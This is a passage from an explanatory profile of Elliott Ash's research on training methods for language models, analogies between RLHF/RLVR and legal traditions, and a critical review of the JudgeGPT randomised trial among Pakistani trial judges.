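The method works well but is expensive, because every answer a user sees costs as much computing as N answers. Amini, Ash and their co-authors therefore train the model to imitate the result, so that a single try gives roughly what the best of N would have been. If q(y) is the probability of an answer under the new model, training reduces

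KL = Σ q(y) × log( q(y) / π_N(y) )

where the sum runs over all possible answers. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical. It is large when the new model often gives answers that best-of-N would almost never return, so training pushes the model away from those above all.

With real text, any one exact answer is extremely unlikely, so π_N(y) is close to N × π(y) × F(y)^(N−1). For N = 4, the best answers become about four times as likely, while an answer in the middle of the range becomes half as likely, since 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5. Only the order of the scores matters, so doubling every score would change nothing. Apertus's training used a different algorithm, but it also relied on an answer's rank rather than its raw score.

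The team tested the method on summarisation and on writing text with a required property. Best-of-N did best, and the imitation came closest to it, ahead of models trained with the standard reinforcement learning objective. The imitation reduces computing by a factor of N, but only to the extent that it succeeds. Any faults in the reward model also carry over. If the reward model scores confident mistakes too highly, best-of-N will tend to select them and the trained model will learn to make them.

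### Precedent and code

In a 2026 book chapter, Ash compares two model-training methods to two legal traditions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rank higher. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains it to give answers that pass an objective check, such as whether an arithmetic result is correct or a program runs properly.

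Courts in common-law countries such as the United States reason largely by analogy with earlier cases. Ash compares this to RLHF, which he says produces models that answer by interpolating between examples, giving more weight to those that people valued. Civil-law countries such as France and Switzerland rely more on written codes, and he compares this to RLVR, which he says produces models that faithfully follow structured reasoning. For legal AI systems that combine several models, he recommends using RLVR models to check compliance with bright-line rules and RLHF models to apply subtler standards.

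*Closing the Loop* (2026) proposes training models to translate law into a form that computers can verify. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) suits bright-line rules such as filing deadlines, because a short program can check a model's answer. In American federal civil cases, for example, a party usually has 30 days after judgment to file a notice of appeal, so if the court enters judgment on 3 March, the last day is 2 April. But checking only the date would also reward a model that reached 2 April by faulty reasoning. The proposal would reward the intermediate steps too. Its test cases come from legal commentary and worked examples, so they also depend on human interpretation.

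In a working paper with Hoyle and three others, Ash gave AI agents the data and a description of the methods from 48 social science papers, but not the code or the results. A program then compared the agents' figures with the published ones, cell by cell. The agents largely recovered the published results. Some failures were the agents' own mistakes, and others arose because a paper hadn't fully described its methods.

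Distinctiveness in trademark law is an example of an open standard. American courts protect a name more readily if it is distinctive, on a scale from invented words to generic ones, but it is hard to separate names that suggest a product's qualities from names that merely describe them. A definition can't settle such cases, so learning from examples seems right. In a 2024 paper, Ash, Shivam Adarsh, Stefan Bechtold, Barton Beebe and Jeanne Fromer trained a program on about 1.5 million American trademark registrations and 2.2 million related decisions by the trademark office. The program predicted the office's actions with 86 percent accuracy, and it could identify the applications for which its predictions were most certain.

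This supports half of the analogy. The examples came from officials applying the law, whereas RLHF usually learns from people who say which answer they prefer. Trademark examiners have to follow precedent and lower courts have to follow higher ones, but raters have no such duty. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) proposes taking the feedback from court opinions instead. But once official decisions have been collected, a developer could also reward a model for predicting them correctly. Because those predictions can be checked objectively, the same open standard would then be suitable for RLVR.

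The two kinds of model also overlap. Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that models trained heavily with RLVR still use large amounts of RLHF. Apertus's charter is another mixture, because it is a written code that a model applies by judgement. Civil codes are also less mechanical than the analogy suggests. Under Article 1 of the Swiss Civil Code, a judge who finds no applicable provision or custom must decide by the rule they would make as a legislator.

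In a working system, choosing which model should answer a question may be the harder problem. American courts can extend the appeal deadline for "excusable neglect", so a case that seems to require only counting days may depend on a legal standard. A person or a model has to identify such cases before the question is assigned.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), by Nicholas Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, also compares models with judges, but it covers only the common law and expressly excludes civil-law systems. Caputo likens precedent to the text a model first learns from, and the model's answer to a court's ruling. In his account, judges turn to values such as justice when precedent allows several outcomes, and alignment is the attempt to give a model something similar. Caputo's analogy therefore places precedent before any human feedback, whereas Ash's equates it with the feedback.

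Caputo also argues that the rule a case lays down is hard to separate from the facts that illustrate it. If so, dividing legal work between a model for rules and a model for standards will often be artificial. Caputo's account describes legal reasoning more convincingly, but Ash's leads to a design that engineers could test by giving the same legal questions to a divided system and to a single model trained both ways.

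In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) describe the field of legal alignment, which includes making AI systems obey the law and adapting methods of legal interpretation to guide their reasoning. Ash is not one of the paper's seventeen authors, but his chapter has much in common with the second aim.

### Public statements and Tracelaw

Ash's writing on AI is mostly about particular uses, such as informing voters or, in his later trial in Pakistan, assisting judges. None of the papers listed on his web page is mainly about how governments should regulate AI or whether it could cause a catastrophe. In his posts on the social network Bluesky up to July 2025, Ash shared papers, job openings and calls for papers, including one for an annual Zurich workshop on AI and economics, but took no general position on AI regulation or risk.

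He is also the founder and developer of Tracelaw, which his web page mentions without describing what it does.

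## The trial of JudgeGPT in Pakistan's courts, 2023 to 2026

JudgeGPT is an AI assistant for trial judges in Pakistan. Ash built it with Sultan Mehmood, an economist at the New Economic School in Moscow; Christoph Goessmann, now at Imperial College London; and the Federal Judicial Academy, which trains Pakistan's judges. They tested it on 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judiciary, and reported the results in July 2026.

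Pakistan had 2.26 million pending cases in 2024, about 82 percent of them in the trial courts. According to *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), the country has fewer than 2 judges per 100,000 people, compared with 8 in Brazil and 22 in the European Union, and its trial judges get little help with research or drafting. The judiciary was already running a "Technology and Law" programme when the researchers arrived. In IEEE Spectrum's *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026), Mehmood recalled that some judges were also using commercial chatbots, which often made up Pakistani case law. He found the judges more optimistic about the technology than the researchers.

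### How JudgeGPT answers a question

JudgeGPT uses retrieval-augmented generation with a collection of 943 statutes and 128,292 court opinions from 1900 to 2024. Most of the opinions come from easylaw.ai, a database that Pakistani judges commonly use.

1. In advance, the system cuts each document into passages of about 1,000 tokens. Neighbouring passages overlap by 128 tokens, so text near a cut keeps some of its context.
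2. When a judge types a question, JudgeGPT turns it into search terms.
3. A keyword formula called BM25 ranks the passages, and JudgeGPT adds the best ten to the question.
4. A model from OpenAI's GPT-4 family writes the answer. Hidden instructions tell it to cite only cases that the search supplied.
5. Footnotes link to the passages, so the judge can open and check them.

BM25 gives rare words more weight than common ones, and each repetition of a word counts for less than the one before. In a passage of average length, a search term that occurs f times adds

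w × f × (k + 1) / (f + k)

to the score, where w is larger for rarer words and k is a setting. If k is 1.2, a common choice, one occurrence adds w, two add about 1.4w and ten add only about 2w. A passage that mentions "smuggling" once can therefore outrank one that repeats "court" many times. But the formula matches words rather than meanings, so it can miss a precedent that makes the same point in different language, unless JudgeGPT happens to choose the right search terms.

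### Three groups and several draws

The trial had three groups. The last two columns of the table show average use compared with the control group, which had no access.

| Group | Judges | JudgeGPT | Course | Extra logins | Extra prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted training | 1,197 | Yes | Using JudgeGPT | 56 | 212 |
| Generic training with access | 180 | Yes | Technology and law | 10 | 25 |
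| Control | 182 | No | Technology and law | – | – |

Ash gave all six lectures in each of the two courses. The targeted course ran on Zoom from 7:30 to 9 in the evening, after court hours. Judges in that course practised research, summarising and drafting with JudgeGPT, and learned to check the tool's citations. Because the control group also took a course with Ash, the attention and the certificate alone can't explain a difference between the groups.

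The team assigned judges in two random draws. In February 2024 it divided the first 979 volunteers into 487 who would start at once and 492 who would wait. News of the password-protected tool then attracted judges who had not registered. According to the AEA RCT Registry, where economists record their plans for experiments, the team added 205 newcomers to the waiting judges and randomly divided the combined group on 26 April 2024. Under the April update to the plan, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), 349 of these 697 judges would take the course in September, and the other 348 would serve as controls until November.

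The revised *Courts of Tomorrow* plan of 30 October 2024 no longer includes the April division. All 492 waiting judges took the targeted course in September. By then the number of newcomers had grown to 580, and on 23 October the team randomly assigned 218 of them to targeted training, 180 to generic training with access and 182 to the control group.

As a result, the final control group contains nobody from the first wave, and the two waves differed somewhat from the start. The 487 judges who started first rated their confidence in legal research at 6.7 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.2 among the eventual controls. The cleanest comparison therefore uses only the October draw. In that comparison, targeted training raised the share of judges who said they often used generative AI by about 8 percentage points, which is not statistically significant. Using the 487 early starters as the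 treated group instead gives an increase of 21 points.

Mehmood and colleagues describe the results as broadly similar across waves but less precise because each comparison has fewer judges. Their point about precision is fair, but the estimates from the October draw are also smaller.

### What the judges used it for

The gap between 212 prompts and 25 arose partly because many judges in the targeted group had the tool for up to a year longer. Their homework also required them to use AI. But the gap remains large when the team counts from the week each judge got access. After 40 weeks, judges with targeted training had sent more than 200 prompts on average, and those with generic training fewer than 50. The trial is strong evidence that judges use such a tool much more when somebody teaches them how.

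In the chat logs, about 40 percent of the average judge's conversations were open legal questions, 17 percent were requests to improve a text and 15 percent were requests to write a new one. The course had warned against open questions, because a model is especially likely to invent an answer when the question isn't tied to a particular law or precedent. Judges who took the course asked proportionally fewer of them than judges with generic training and used JudgeGPT more for editing and summarising, but open questions remained the most common use.

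In about a fifth of all prompts, judges delegated what the team calls substantive work, such as deciding a case or writing the reasoning with little guidance. One judge described a dispute between two brothers over their late father's business and asked how the case should be decided. Another asked whether an accused smuggler was entitled to bail.

Training lowered the proportion of prompts that delegated inappropriately, according to IEEE Spectrum. But it almost certainly raised the number of such prompts. A fifth of 212 prompts is about 42, more than the average judge with generic training sent in total. Judges may not have adopted the answers to these prompts, and the logs don't show how often they did.

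Hallucination, when a model makes up facts or sources, is the other obvious danger. Ash told the magazine that the way to fix it "isn't just more intelligent models" but connecting them to a tool that can search and verify the sources. This could plausibly work for invented cases, because a judge can see whether a citation leads to a real document. It helps less when the case is real but does not support the sentence that cites it, which JudgeGPT leaves to the judge to check.

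The trial does not test Ash's view, because he and his co-authors did not report hallucination rates and no group received a chatbot without the search to compare with JudgeGPT. They could fill part of this gap by having lawyers check every citation in a random sample of answers from the logs they already have.

### Did the courts resolve more cases?

Pakistan's court statistics count resolved cases by district, not by judge. The team therefore used difference-in-differences to compare districts where many judges had taken the course with districts where few had. In simplified form:

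cases resolved = district effect + year effect + β × share trained × post + controls + error

Here "post" is 1 in 2024 and 0 in the three earlier years. The share trained counts only the 487 judges who started in the first group, divided by the number of judges working in the district in 2023. The estimate of β is 9,239, which is how many more cases a district would resolve in a year if all its judges had taken the course. At the median exposure of 20 percent, the gain is

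0.20 × 9,239 ≈ 1,848 cases

The average district resolves about 29,200 cases a year, so this is an increase of 6.3 percent.

Pakistan Today's *AI use in trial courts raised disposals by 6pc* (2026) gave the gain as "6.3pc, or 1,848 cases". This is an estimate for one district, though readers could easily mistake it for a national total. The percentage combines the median exposure with the average caseload, which a few very busy districts pull up. The median number of cases resolved in a district in a year is 11,731, and 1,848 would be about 16 percent of that.

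If only a fifth of the judges produced the whole gain, each of them must have resolved about a third more cases than before, which is another reason the estimate is less modest than it looks. IEEE Spectrum reports the researchers' figure as 38.5 more cases a month for each trained judge. But these judges each sent only about 22 prompts a month, so each prompt would have to account for nearly two extra cases. Some cases may need little work to close, and the course may have changed how judges worked when they weren't using JudgeGPT. The estimate may also include the effects of something other than the tool.

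One possible explanation is that some districts were more enthusiastic about reform than others. The order in which volunteers started was random, but the number of volunteers in each district was not. If the head of a district's courts urged colleagues both to register and to clear old cases, that district would have a high share of trained judges and a rising number of resolved cases even if JudgeGPT had no effect. The reported regressions control for the number of judges and vacancies, but not for the number of volunteers. Adding that control would better isolate the random variation in training.

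In their checks, Mehmood and colleagues found that districts with more trained judges and those with fewer looked similar before the trial and had followed similar trends. The result held when the team left out any one region. When they randomly reshuffled the treatment 1,000 times, the actual estimate was far larger than almost all of the reshuffled ones. Trained judges did not report longer hours, which counts against the idea that they simply worked more. When the team used the logarithm of the number of trained judges instead of their share, the estimate was still positive, but with all controls it was significant only at the 10 percent level.

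These checks make it unlikely that the gain was due to chance or to one unusual region. They are weaker evidence against some other change in keen districts in 2024, the only year of court data after the training began. Data for 2025 should help by showing whether the gain lasted and whether it spread as more judges took the course.

The paper's summary statistics also list the share of trained judges with an average of 1.68 and a maximum of 48, although a share cannot be larger than 1. This may be a mistake only in the table. But if the regression used the same numbers, multiplying its result by 0.20 would not give the effect of training a fifth of the judges, and the 6.3 percent figure would be wrong.

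The team also estimates that every dollar spent on JudgeGPT saved the courts about $38.50, or $11.80 if the cost per user roughly tripled. It valued the extra cases at the cost of hiring more judges to resolve them. Both figures depend on the same district estimate, and no court has cut its budget by that amount.

### Were the decisions any good?

The team first used appeals to check whether decisions got worse as courts resolved more cases. Appeals average about 19 per 1,000 resolved cases, and the rate fell slightly in districts with more trained judges, by less than 1 percent at typical exposure. This fall is not statistically significant under the strictest corrections for testing several outcomes, but the absence of a clear rise is mildly reassuring. However, these are appeals within the district courts, and it may take years before reversals by higher courts show whether the decisions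 were sound.

Pakistan does not systematically digitise trial court judgments, so the second check used judgments that judges had written before and after the training and submitted as part of the course. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini compared pairs of judgments by the same judge. It rated the later one better about 59 percent of the time for judges who received targeted training, compared with 42 percent for the control group.

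Two experienced Pakistani lawyers rated 90 of the pairs without knowing which judgment came first. They agreed with the model 70.6 percent of the time and with each other 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. The model's ratings therefore predict a lawyer's opinion nearly as well as another lawyer's ratings do. That is a respectable result for such a subjective task, but lawyers and models may both prefer polished prose, which JudgeGPT is good at producing. Neither the lawyers nor the model checked whether the judge had got the facts right.

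The improvement is also uncertain. The estimate is based on only 259 judges, and random assignment only weakly predicted which of them used JudgeGPT. A statistical test designed for that situation did not rule out that neither form of access affected quality (p = 0.194, where 0.05 is the usual threshold).

A seemingly less favourable result is that judgments contained about three fewer references to statutes and precedents after targeted training, compared with an average of about seven in the control group. Mehmood and colleagues note that this fall is not significant, which is true when each group with access is tested separately. But the same joint test rejects the possibility that neither group changed (p = 0.037). This could be chance, since several outcomes were examined, and fewer references may also mean tighter writing. The fall still deserves a closer look because the tool is meant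 to help with legal research.

Many judges in the control group also used AI, which complicates all these comparisons. Only about a quarter of judges knew any language model before the trial, but by the follow-up survey 55 percent of the controls said they used generative AI at least once or twice a week. A detection program classified about 15 percent of the text in their judgments as AI-generated. The trial therefore compares JudgeGPT and its training with whatever AI tools judges found on their own. It probably understates the effects, good or bad, of using AI compared with not using it at all.

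### Reactions

Pakistan's Supreme Court discussed JudgeGPT in Ishfaq Ahmed v Mushtaq Ahmed, before the trial had any results. The case was an ordinary civil dispute, but Justice Syed Mansoor Ali Shah used it to write about AI in the courts. The trial's authors date the judgment to 2024, but *Judicial Use of AI in Pakistan* (2025) dates it to April 2025, and Daily Times reported it as news on 12 April 2025 in *SC recommends AI guidelines for judiciary in landmark verdict*.

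Shah wrote that courts should welcome AI with "careful optimism", but only to support judges, not to replace them. He recommended formal guidelines and advised judges who use JudgeGPT to verify its references. He also praised the tool, but he was not independent of the project. He had been a leading figure on the judiciary's automation committee, and the paper thanks him for his guidance on developing JudgeGPT.

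In July 2025 Margaret Satterthwaite, the UN special rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, called the trial "important" in a report to the General Assembly. She wrote that such studies could show objectively how AI affects judges' productivity and the quality of their rulings. The trial's results came out a year later, so she was endorsing only the decision to run it.

IEEE Spectrum published independent comments on the results in August 2026. David Autor, an economist at MIT, found the 6.3 percent figure credible, though not overwhelming, and expected it to grow as judges used the tool more. John Zeleznikow, a professor of law and technology at La Trobe University in Australia, accepted that the courts were handling more cases more quickly, but doubted that this showed any improvement in the quality of justice. He thought AI was useful only if judges diligently verified its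 output.

Zeleznikow's doubt is hard to answer with the data so far. Appeals and well-written judgments are signs of quality, but a litigant can lose wrongly and be unable to afford an appeal. But delay is also an injustice. One judge in the trial told the magazine anonymously that their caseload had not fallen below 1,000 in more than a decade, and that finding precedents used to take hours and now takes one prompt. The judge also described asking JudgeGPT for the crux of a ten-page precedent instead of reading it, which is quick but makes it harder to notice if the summary leaves out a qualification.

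Ash offered a practical defence, arguing that judges are already using AI, so it is sensible to give them better tools and training, add technical safeguards and encourage them not to rely on the tool too much. He also pointed out that the published figures cover only the first nine months, and that the team has since updated the model and the database.
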